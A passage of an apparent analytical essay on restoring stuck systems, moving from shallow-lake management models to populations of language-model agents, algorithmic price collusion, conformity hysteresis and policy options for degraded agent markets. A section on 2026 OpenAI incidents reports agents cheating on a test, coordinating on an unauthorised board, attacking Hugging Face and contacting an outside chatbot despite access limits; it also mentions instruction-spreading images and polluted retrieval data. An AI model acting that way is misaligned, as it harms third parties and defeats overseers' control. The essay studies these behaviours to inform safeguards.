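The last column gives indifference points, also called Skiba points, where restoring the lake and accepting its turbid state are equally good. Restoration is worthwhile only below this point, because above it the clean-up costs more than its discounted benefit. A higher discount rate moves the point towards cleaner water, so fewer turbid lakes are worth restoring.

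An indifference point divides the lake's starting conditions by where a planner should choose to take the lake, whereas a basin boundary divides them by where the lake will go if the load stays the same.

More complete models let the planner change the load at every moment. In Wagener's example, with b = 0.55, c = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the indifference point is near x = 0.85. If the lake starts below that point, the best plan begins with very little load and raises it gradually, and the lake ends up clear at x = 0.35. If the lake starts above it, the best plan keeps the load high, and the lake ends up turbid at x = 1.76. The clear outcome scores about −2.6 and the turbid one about −3.1, but a planner who starts above 0.85 still accepts a permanently worse lake because reaching the better one would require a long period with very little farming.

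At a discount rate of zero, only the permanent outcome would count, so the planner in this example would restore the lake from any starting point. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, found a similar pattern for b = 0.6 and c = 1. The best plan leads to clear water from every starting point if the discount rate is below about 10 per cent, but at higher rates the outcome can depend on where the lake starts. Kiseleva and Wagener (2010), in *Bifurcations of optimal vector fields in the shallow lake model*, mapped how the best plans change with the discount rate, the lake's natural resilience and its importance to society.

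At high discount rates, the single point where the planner switches plans can disappear. Wagener describes a steady state in its place, near which the best policy is to keep the lake close to its current condition for a long time and decide later. At low rates, the planner chooses a direction immediately and moves away from the critical range as fast as possible.

The Netherlands once applied a standard discount rate of 7 per cent a year, and later replaced it with 2.5 per cent plus an allowance that depends on the project. If the yearly cost of a clean-up equals the yearly gain afterwards, the clean-up must finish within 10 years to be worthwhile at 7 per cent, but within 28 years at 2.5 per cent. Many lakes take 10 to 15 years to adjust to a lower load, so the choice of rate could decide whether a government restores them.

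The scoring formula probably overstates the cost of restoration. As the load approaches zero, ln a falls without limit, so even a brief complete stop to the inflow would score as infinitely bad. In practice, farmers could be compensated for a few years without fertiliser. The formula also leaves out the option of a shock, which would shorten the costly period.

A limited budget can rule out restoration even when restoration would be worth the money. Feichtinger, Grass and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Management of Shallow Lakes Facing a Possible Catastrophe*, modelled a lake where some economic activity must continue and clean-up spending is capped. With a large budget and fairly cheap measures, managers could clean a lake that had passed a pollution threshold, but doing so would cost more than it was worth. They could not clean it at all if the budget were slightly smaller. Exactly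 at the threshold, spending the whole budget would only stop the pollution from increasing.

### When several parties share the lake

Reducing the driver is harder if no single authority controls it. Each community around a lake gets the full benefit of its own fertiliser but bears only part of the damage. Mäler and colleagues show that n identical communities acting separately would let as much fertiliser run into the lake as a single planner who gave clear water only 1/n of its full weight.

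They compare the best joint plan for two communities (b = 0.6, c = 1) with the two outcomes in which neither gains by changing only its own load.

| Outcome | Total load | Phosphorus x | Score for each community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint plan | 0.100 | 0.33 | −3.10 |
| Separate decisions, clear lake | 0.101 | 0.36 | −3.11 |
| Separate decisions, turbid lake | 0.211 | 1.51 | −4.53 |

While the lake is clear, the lack of coordination leaves the communities almost no worse off, because both avoid the collapse threshold. In the turbid lake it leaves them much worse off, and a later agreement cannot return directly to the joint plan. The load has to fall from 0.211 to below 0.090, a cut of 57 per cent, before it can rise to 0.100.

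A phosphorus tax can achieve that cut. The ideal tax would change continuously, which is impractical, so Mäler and colleagues also tested a constant one. With two communities, it led the lake to the best long-term state from either starting point, but with 100, it could leave a turbid lake stuck at about x = 1.00. The number of polluters therefore affects which policy will work, even in the same lake.

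### How the three strategies compare

The records and models together suggest the following differences.

| | Shock | Sustained driver reduction | Reshaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One or two years in lakes, if it works | Often more than a decade in lakes | From a season for sediment treatment to decades for soil |
| Running cost | None if the new state holds, otherwise repeated treatment | Continues as long as the cut does | Low if the new feedback sustains itself, otherwise repeated treatment |
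| Side effects | Can kill species that managers want to keep | Lost production or jobs | Hard to predict, and can include new stable states |
| Can managers reverse it? | Only slowly, by restocking or replanting | Yes, by letting the driver rise again | Flow and water level yes, dredging hardly |
| If the threshold was misjudged | Nearly all the effort is lost | A partial gain lasts as long as the cut | The bad state is weaker while the change lasts |

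As an example of the last row, suppose the managers of a lake with a load of 0.05 think that b is 0.54, when it is really 0.52. They expect the boundary to be at 0.69 and use a shock to lower x to 0.65. But the true boundary is at 0.58, so x returns to 1.31, and the managers gain only a better estimate of b.

If they rely on a load cut instead, they expect the lake to clear below a load of 0.038 and cut the load to 0.035. This also fails, but x settles at 1.21, and the shock needed to clear the lake falls from 0.73 to 0.51. Reshaping the landscape by raising b from 0.52 to 0.54 does not clear the lake either, but it reduces the necessary shock to 0.45.

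A cheap shock can still be worth the risk, especially when reducing the load would take decades. But managers who are unsure where the threshold is risk less by spending first on a measure that still does some good if it falls short.

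## What happens when a population of AI agents in a bad state is disturbed?

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions with little human supervision. Most new agents run on a large language model, a system that learns to read and write ordinary language from huge amounts of text. Many agents run by different parties form an AI agent ecosystem when they respond to one another through shared markets, tools, messages or data. Such an ecosystem could also get stuck in a bad state, for example if sellers' agents keep prices high by reacting to one another.

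Researchers can copy a whole population of simulated agents, disturb one copy and compare it with the other, which they cannot do with a lake. However, most experiments so far use small groups in simple games, usually with the same model behind every agent, so the results may not carry over to agents in everyday use.

### Forcing a price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers that set their prices by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation. The sellers ended up charging more than competing sellers would, although nobody had told them to cooperate. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both returned to high prices within a few periods.

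*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeats this test on 1,024 pairs of sellers. Before the shock, the average price was 1.775, about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. After the forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.303, to roughly the competitive level. In 1,006 pairs, both prices then returned to their earlier level or cycle, after 4.7 periods on average. The high-price state is therefore stable against a shock of this size, but the test does not show whether a larger shock would lead to a different stable state.

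The agents have too little memory to keep track of a long price war. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that they return to high prices in small steps. After one period of punishment, both agents charge the same low price. Each then responds to a matched price by charging slightly more, and this repeats until they reach the old level, but only if they raise their prices together.

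*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* questions whether the rival's price cut is a punishment that deters undercutting, as economists often interpret it. In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one agent could have earned more by pricing differently against its partner. The high prices can still be stable because agents that have finished learning follow fixed rules that lead back to them. If the agents kept learning, one might find the more profitable strategy, and the high prices might not last.

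### Sellers that run on language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents running on GPT-4 into the same kind of market. Each agent saw the prices of the last 100 periods and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for itself to read in the next period. The researchers tested two instructions, running the market 21 times with each, for 300 periods per run. Prices were above the competitive level of 1.47 with both instructions. They averaged 1.69 when the instruction mentioned that undercutting sells more. When it stressed profit instead, they were higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price of about 1.93. In February 2026, agents running on the newer GPT-5.2 charged an average of 1.79 with the profit instruction.

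Fish and colleagues disturbed the agents' notes instead of forcing a price cut. They rewound each run to an early period, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set its price again. This raised the price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both changes are less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. This is good evidence that the notes influence prices. But the researchers compared only the next price, and only in periods 2 to 13, so the experiment cannot show whether a settled market would recover from a shock.

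Ordinary price movements give a rough idea of how fast prices might recover from a disturbance. With the profit instruction, a GPT-4 agent's price in each period carried over 0.484 of its own previous deviation from average and 0.103 of its rival's. If both prices fell by the same amount, 0.587 of the drop would remain after one period and about 7 per cent after five. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the study with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and got 0.919 and 0.077. These add up to 0.996, so 98 per cent of the drop would remain after five periods.

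The two estimates point in opposite directions, and neither can replace a forced price cut. The formula assumes each market has a single resting price, so it could not detect a second. Garra also warns that prices had largely stopped moving in the periods used for the estimate.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes a more direct test for language-model sellers. Three times per session, the researchers copy the market, make one seller in the copy undercut the other, and run both versions for six more periods. They count the rival's reaction as punishment only if it is clearly measurable and makes the undercutting unprofitable. Six periods should be enough to detect a reaction, but Q-learning pairs took almost five on average to recover, so the test could miss a slower recovery.

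Garra also tried three ways of lowering prices: a warning in the instructions that someone was monitoring the market, a hidden penalty that grew with persistent overcharging, and an additional seller that set random prices around the competitive level. The table shows the results for the profit instruction, with seven runs per row.

| Measure | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above the competitive price |
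|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.47 | 6 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 1.47 | 3 |
| Additional seller | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0 |

The penalty worked even though the agents' notes contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. But Garra seems to have applied each measure from the first period, so the experiment tests whether the measures prevent high prices, not whether they can end high prices that are already established. It also does not show whether prices would stay low if the regulator later withdrew the penalty or the additional seller left.

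### Overturning a convention

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) disturbed populations of agents that had already settled on a shared name. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. The agents remembered only their last few rounds, and their instructions did not mention that they belonged to a larger group. Even so, whole populations came to use the same name.

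Neither name is better than the other, so neither convention is a bad state. Still, most populations drifted towards the same name, which Ashery and colleagues call the strong convention. They then started populations in full agreement on one name and added committed agents that always used the other name. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | To overturn the strong convention | To overturn the weak convention |
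|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people that found a threshold of 25 per cent. Below the threshold, the population settled into a mixture of the two names. The Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weak name without any committed agents, so it was not a stable state for them.

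The committed agents stayed in the population, so they applied lasting pressure rather than a one-off shock. A separate test suggests that a completed change would usually outlast the group that caused it. Populations that began in full agreement, with no committed agents, kept their convention in every case except when Llama 3.1 agents had agreed on the weak name. A committed group of 10 could impose that name on Llama 3.1 agents, but the others would probably go back to the strong one once the group left.

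All four models are now old, and each threshold comes from only 3 to 10 runs. *Indirect tipping* (2026) studies populations of up to 10,000 agents. Chance mattered less in larger populations, so the outcome was easier to predict. Replacing one convention with another also took fewer committed agents when a third convention was present.

### Raising the pressure and removing it

Two studies from 2026 tested for hysteresis by adding stubborn agents to a population and then removing them. In both, some populations stayed in their new state after those agents were removed.

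De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. A typical population had 50 agents. At each step, one agent saw what all the others currently supported and chose between opinions A and B, with no memory of earlier steps. Let m be the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B. The probability of choosing A closely followed

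P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their own bias towards A. In a large population, opinion is in balance when

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, for example, the solutions are m = 0.97, m = −0.20 and m = −0.93. The middle solution is the boundary between the starting points that lead to each of the other two. If more than 60 per cent of the agents start with B, over 96 per cent end up supporting B, even though each agent leans slightly towards A. With β = 2, the state with a B majority disappears if the bias h is above about 0.27. If β is 1 or less, there is only one stable state whatever the bias.

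De Marzo and colleagues call a population misaligned if it settles on the opinion it would reject when starting from an even split, whether or not that opinion is harmful. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where such a state can last.

One pair of opposing views was about whether to classify gender by self-identification or by biological sex. Gemma populations that started evenly split always settled on self-identification, but when 90 per cent started out favouring biological sex, almost all runs stayed with that view. The researchers then added 35 stubborn supporters of biological sex to a population of 50 and later withdrew them. The population switched to biological sex and did not switch back. But when they added 225 stubborn supporters of non-renewable energy in another experiment, the population went back to favouring renewable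 energy as soon as those agents were withdrawn.

They also varied the stubborn group gradually, from strong support for one opinion, through zero, to strong support for the other, and back. For the gender pair, the population's opinion changed at different points in the two directions, and with no stubborn agents present the population could hold either opinion. This resembles the lake with b below 0.5, which stays turbid even if the inflow stops. Unlike the managers of such a lake, the researchers could push the driver past zero by adding stubborn agents who supported the opposite opinion, and this moved the population back.

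In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026), 30 agents on a network decided whether to believe a statement about tomorrow's temperature in Boston. The driver was the share of agents that never gave up the belief. The researchers raised this share from zero until every agent believed the statement, then lowered it back to zero, and every agent still believed it. The gap between the upward and downward paths was widest for implausible statements, because these needed the largest share of committed agents to spread but were just as persistent afterwards.

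Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment supports the claim that a consensus survives when the pressure stops. They go further and conclude that it is far harder to remove than to establish, but to test this they would have had to add agents that persistently reject the belief. The results held for a second small model and for statements about commuting times. With the second model, though, the gap disappeared for plausible statements, perhaps because the agents accepted these without any pressure.

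Together the two studies are good evidence that hysteresis can occur in populations of language-model agents, but much weaker evidence about agents in everyday use, which can check facts, use tools and face the consequences of mistakes. In both studies the agents answered a narrow question after reading how many others agreed, which probably strengthens conformity. Some of the states may also be long transients, since chance could eventually tip a small population back.

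*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports 104 runs with more capable models in a simulated economy. Interventions either moved the population to a different state or had no measurable effect. In one setting, raising the incentive for control by 8 per cent had no effect, while lowering a competing incentive by the same absolute amount switched the outcome completely. The researchers describe this comparison as exploratory. As with lakes, a sudden jump alone does not prove hysteresis.

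### Shared fisheries that end at collapse

The agent experiments closest to the fisheries and pastures discussed earlier are simulations of shared resources. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called GovSim. In its fishing scenario, five agents decide each month how much to catch and then discuss the result. The simulation lasts 12 months (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025), and the agents succeed if they don't exhaust the stock.

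Most models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Without communication, agents overused it by 22 per cent. Asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way made the resource last four months longer.

Later versions change the group or its rules. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies groups with unequal power, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns relationships between the agents. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents can propose and vote on rules, fine those who catch too much, and expel members. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the share of runs in which the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to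 feed all five agents, but the test partly guarantees this result, because no rule about sharing the catch could have fed them all.

These simulations mostly measure whether agents can avoid a collapse, not whether they can recover from one. In the GovSim setup that *Relational Priors* uses, a run ends as soon as the resource collapses. To study recovery, researchers would have to leave a small stock alive, let the agents continue, and compare measures such as a temporary fishing ban and a lasting rule change. No such experiment seems to exist yet.

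### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what happened instead in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

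Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating. METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

The board could have created a self-reinforcing loop, in which each agent's findings drew in other agents, who added their own. But the agents had the same task and probably similar training, so many might have behaved this way without influencing one another. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI in total, and Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) notes that the company had still not disclosed everything.

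The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. Containment came a week too late to end the attack, although it may have prevented another one. The attack could have stopped because the test finished, Hugging Face blocked it, or the agents had achieved their goal.

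OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* in September. On 20 September, after training had resumed, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot despite limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had announced a second, broader pause, covering all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India described the chatbot incident as the trigger, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

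This sequence is not evidence of a stable bad state, though it resembles a relapse, because the September incident involved a single agent and a different kind of behaviour. The pauses don't test for a stable bad state either, because switching agents off leaves no population that could return to its earlier state. One could test for such a state by repeating the July conditions in a closed simulation, shutting down the message board or removing some of the agents, and checking whether the remaining agents began to coordinate again.

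The cause may also lie in the agents' training rather than in their interaction. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR asked whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address its root causes. If training is the cause, the behaviour could return after every restart, even in agents that have never exchanged a message.

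## Which strategy would suit a degraded AI agent ecosystem?

No one seems to have documented an AI agent ecosystem in everyday use that stayed in a bad state after its driver had eased. The nearest real case may be German petrol stations, many of which adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017. Where two stations competed, their margins rose by 28 per cent, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025). The increase is evidence of harm, but it does not show that the market was stuck. Advice on restoring a degraded agent ecosystem is therefore inferred from small experiments, largely untested proposals, and the comparison with lakes, fisheries and rangelands.

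### A dishonest market and a polluted data store

In one example of a degraded ecosystem, agents in a market cheat because others do. Sellers' agents misdescribe their goods, buyers' agents stop paying extra for quality they cannot check, and honest sellers then earn less than cheats. In a second example, agents share a store of data, such as web pages or a database they search before answering, that has filled up with their own false output.

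| | Dishonest market | Polluted data |
|---|---|---|
| Bad state | Most agents misdescribe what they sell | Much of what agents retrieve is false text by other agents |
| Driver | The gain from cheating | The flow of unchecked agent output |
| Feedback | Buyers who expect cheating won't pay for honesty | Agents repeat false text and publish it again |
| Slow store | Fake reviews, false records and agents' memories | The text itself, its copies, and models trained on it |

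The market example has some experimental support. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), GPT-5.1 agents traded services where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as with car repairs. When agents met only once and sellers had no liability, the market largely broke down, partly because sellers regularly offered deals that buyers could expect to lose on. When agents met repeatedly, sellers lowered their prices and buyers came back. This is evidence for the bad state but not for the feedback, because sellers were dishonest by default rather than because others had cheated first.

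Several studies cover parts of the loop that pollutes the data. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes how agents retrieve text from the web, write new text based on it, and publish the result for other agents to retrieve. Errors can build up quickly along such a chain. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested how well it could answer factual questions about the original from each new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Newer models may preserve facts better than GPT-3.5.

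Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, expect the decline to happen in two stages. AI-written pages first crowd out other sources in search results, and then low-quality or malicious pages get through. In the simulations in *RAG Collapse* (2026), a single document written by the system itself could trigger a collapse in its answers, because such documents influenced the answers disproportionately.

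### What each strategy would mean for agents

A shock would mean shutting the agents down and restarting them from clean copies, without their old memories. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses rollbacks, tools for undoing what agents have done. For instance, a bank can void a payment, and the administrator of a message channel can delete instructions that hijack any agent that reads them.

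*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) also proposes circuit breakers, which would slow or halt agents automatically if, say, transactions suddenly became much more frequent. They could start by limiting a few very active agents and go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. A precedent is the crash of May 2010, when trading stopped briefly after US shares had lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. But a pause alone is hardly a shock, because agents that resume with the same memories and data are still in the same basin.

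Lowering the driver means reducing what agents gain from harmful behaviour, or how much of it they can do. A market platform could hold each payment until someone has checked the work. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes ERC-8183, a technical standard proposed in February 2026 for holding payments this way. The platform could also limit the tools an agent can use, or charge a small fee for every interaction between agents.

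*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests charging agents a fee to add text to a shared data store, with higher fees for text more similar to the verified entries already there. An agent that submitted something 95 per cent redundant would pay a high fee. Similarity is a poor guide to truth, though, so an agent that submitted a new falsehood would pay little unless someone also checked the submissions.

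Reshaping could start with identity. In the model in *Tempting the Agent*, an agent that destroys a well-established identity by cheating gives up future income. This loss deters cheating only if a new identity is expensive or a good reputation takes a long time to rebuild. *Distributional AGI Safety* would register each agent under a permanent identity tied to its legal owner. Agents would also put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes work, and forfeit it if they acted maliciously or negligently. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adds credentials that regulators could revoke, and proof that a real, unique person controls an account, so that one operator cannot pose as thousands of people.

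Liability would have a similar effect by making developers or users pay for harm. Hammond and colleagues point out that it is often unclear who would have to pay. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, neither may be liable, and there is little case law on what they should expect.

Changing the underlying model can remove a bad state. De Marzo and colleagues found that populations running on Gemma could get stuck on the view about classifying gender, but those running on Llama 3.1 8B never did, whatever the starting majority. Hammond and colleagues suggest using a variety of models so that agents are less likely to fail in the same way at once. The Gemma and Llama experiments did not test this, because every agent in a population ran on the same model.

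A fixed rate limit on submissions lowers the driver, while a limit that tightens automatically as false reports increase changes the stability landscape by adding a feedback that opposes the old one.

### Would a reset last?

A small model shows why a reset may fail without other measures. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data. Let h be the share of agents that are honest, and suppose that operators copy whichever behaviour earns more. In suitable units, an honest agent's advantage over a cheat is h − g + p, where g is the gain from cheating and p is the penalty a cheat can expect. Honesty therefore pays once the honest share exceeds θ = g − p. If leftover bad data also turns honest agents dishonest at a rate m, then

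dh/dt = h(1 − h)(h − θ) − mh

A market with no honest agents stays that way, so h = 0 is always a balance point. Any others satisfy

(1 − h)(h − θ) = m

The left side is largest halfway between θ and 1, where it equals (1 − θ)²/4. With θ = 0.6 this maximum is 0.04. If m is 0.05, the honest share falls from any starting point, so no reset lasts. With θ = 0.3 the maximum is 0.1225, and the equation has two solutions:

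h = ½[1 + θ ± √((1 − θ)² − 4m)] = 0.38 and 0.92

If a reset makes more than about 38 per cent of the agents honest, the honest share then settles near 92 per cent, while the gain from a smaller reset fades. The table shows other combinations.

| θ | m | Honest share a reset must exceed | Where it then settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | no reset lasts | – |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 50% | 90% |
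| 0.3 | 0.05 | 38% | 92% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 5% | 95% |
| −0.1 | 0.05 | 0% | 95% |

A reset that is going to fail can look successful for some time. Suppose a reset makes every agent honest when θ = 0.6 and m = 0.05. After 13 units of model time, 80 per cent are still honest, and after 28 units 60 per cent are, but after 37 units only 10 per cent are. The operators can use this delay to clean the data. If they remove all the bad data within 28 units, the honest share is still above θ and climbs back towards 100 per cent. If they can only lower m to 0.03, they have about 23 units to do it.

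Cutting the gain from cheating from 0.6 to 0.3 has the same effect on θ as introducing a penalty of 0.3. But the gain cannot fall below zero, so lowering it can bring θ down only to 0. The dishonest state is then still stable, although a reset only has to make slightly more than 5 per cent of the agents honest. A penalty can exceed the gain and push θ below −m, where the dishonest state is no longer stable and even a few honest agents multiply. Lowering the gain is like cutting the inflow to the lake when b is below 0.5, which can never clear the lake on its own.

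The penalty for cheating cannot exceed the cost of a new identity, because a cheat can abandon its old identity and buy another. If g is 0.6 and a new identity with a good reputation costs 0.2, θ cannot fall below 0.4. A reset that made more than half the agents honest would still last.

The model treats m as constant. In a real market, cheats would add to the bad data and honest agents would dilute it, so both states would probably be harder to leave than in the model.

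### Where the comparison with ecosystems breaks down

The comparison holds best where past behaviour leaves something behind that affects present behaviour. Agent populations have kept a consensus after the agents that imposed it were gone. False text can also stay in a database, much as phosphorus stays in lake mud.

Agent ecosystems differ from lakes most in speed. Removing charr from Takvatn took six years, and the trout then had to grow and breed. An operator can replace thousands of agents with saved copies much faster. The operator can also test a measure on a copy of the system first. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace for this kind of test, in which researchers can change rules on warranties or reputation while keeping the rest of the market the same. Both differences make shocks more attractive for agents than for lakes.

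A bad state is also more likely to return if it spreads quickly. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single malicious image could spread harmful instructions among up to a million agents through their ordinary interactions. If the number of affected agents doubled with each round of contact, one overlooked agent would affect a million others within 20 rounds. A reset of agents may therefore have to remove every copy of the harmful instructions, whereas a shock to a lake can leave some phosphorus behind if it pushes the lake well past the basin boundary.

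A shutdown might not reach every agent. The user may be the only person able to monitor an agent that runs on their own computer, and developers cannot recall a model they have released openly. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents with their own digital wallets and identities, independent of any human operator. Agents that escaped the shutdown could carry the old behaviour back into a market that everyone else had reset.

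A restart also works only if the clean copies behave well. The GPT-5.1 sellers were dishonest by default, so restarting them would bring back dishonest sellers. Instructions to consider others' interests made them less dishonest but did not improve their pricing.

The choice of model can matter as much as the restart. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which later generations of agents could inherit successful strategies from earlier ones. Populations using Claude cooperated in 80 to 90 per cent of cases across generations, while those using GPT-4 started at about 70 per cent and declined. If most agents in an ecosystem use the same model, its developer could improve them all with one update, but could also introduce a new fault into them all.

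Once people and firms rely on agents, a shutdown would disrupt their work in a way that draining a pond does not. Hospitals might lose their scheduling, and shops might lose their deliveries. Some earlier harm would also remain, because a rollback cannot undo an injury or make people forget a secret.

Agents and their operators can adapt to the measures against them. Chan and colleagues warn that if rollbacks were always available, developers and users would have less reason to prevent mistakes. Operators banned from a market could return under new names. Careful operators may also lose business, because safety checks make their agents slower and more expensive to run. *AgentCity* (2026) argues that identity, reputation and legal enforcement are insufficient for agents that are temporary, use pseudonyms or operate across borders. This is a serious objection to reshaping, though less so where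 one platform controls who can trade.

### Which strategy should come first?

The case for a shock is strongest when one operator controls all the agents, has clean copies of the agents and data, and can tolerate an outage. OpenAI could pause its own agents in 2026 because it ran them. A restart can end harm within hours, before it spreads further, whereas new identity or liability rules may take years. In the small model, a reset is also necessary while θ is above −m, because the dishonest state remains stable. Before restarting the real system, the operator should restart a closed copy of it, including its data, and watch the copy for longer than the harm took to develop. If the bad behaviour returns, the real restart would probably fail too.

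An operator who controls the agents but can't clean the data quickly should normally lower the driver or change the rules before restarting. In an emergency, the operator can restart immediately and use the time before a relapse to clean the data.

Cleaning the polluted data means removing false entries and rebuilding anything that agents derived from them. This is much easier if the database records who wrote each entry and when. Where the bad text cannot be removed, a better search method may reduce its effect by keeping agents from retrieving it. When Yu and colleagues mixed malicious pages into a collection, a standard keyword-based method exposed about 19 per cent of the harmful content, while methods that used a language model to rank the pages suppressed it more effectively.

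When nobody knows whether the ecosystem is stuck, the best first step is to lower the driver, which here is the gain from cheating. If agents cheat simply because it is profitable, there may be only one stable state, and a restart would achieve little. Lowering the gain helps in either case, and operators can usually reverse a fee or a limit if it does more harm than good. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) makes a related case for changing incentives. It argues that agents tend to behave worse when honesty conflicts with profit, and that most research has only diagnosed this or tried to change the models, although a marketplace operator controls the incentives.

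However, a small cut may have no visible effect. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, 20 agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 chose among positions that paid different amounts. When the bonus researchers offered for one position exceeded the most the agents could earn elsewhere, all the agents moved there. When the two amounts were close, the outcome varied from run to run. An operator that sees no response to a small change should try a larger one before concluding that incentives do not matter.

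The case for reshaping is strongest when nobody controls most of the agents. A platform can't restart agents that belong to others, but it can refuse entry to those without a verified owner or a deposit. Reshaping is also the only one of the three strategies that can remove the dishonest state in the model, so later disturbances would be less likely to cause a lasting relapse. But cheats can move to a platform with weaker rules. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar point about how closely the agent economy is connected to the human one, which depends on many people's choices rather than any single actor's.

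The first measures should therefore work without everyone's cooperation. Chan and colleagues note that rollbacks and tools for supervising agents are useful even if few others adopt them, whereas agent IDs help only if other parties recognise them. A large platform can start with its own entry rules and later make them compatible with those of other platforms.

When stopping the whole service would cost too much, the operator can restart part of it. Suppose it can replace only 20 per cent of the agents in a dishonest market with θ = 0.3 and m = 0.05. If the new agents are spread across the market, the honest share stays below the 38 per cent boundary and they turn dishonest. If they trade only with one another in a separate section, that section starts with only honest agents, and its honest share settles near 92 per cent. The operator can then gradually admit more agents, as long as the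 section's honest share stays well above 38 per cent. This works only if the section's data are no worse than the rest of the market's and its entry checks can keep cheats out.
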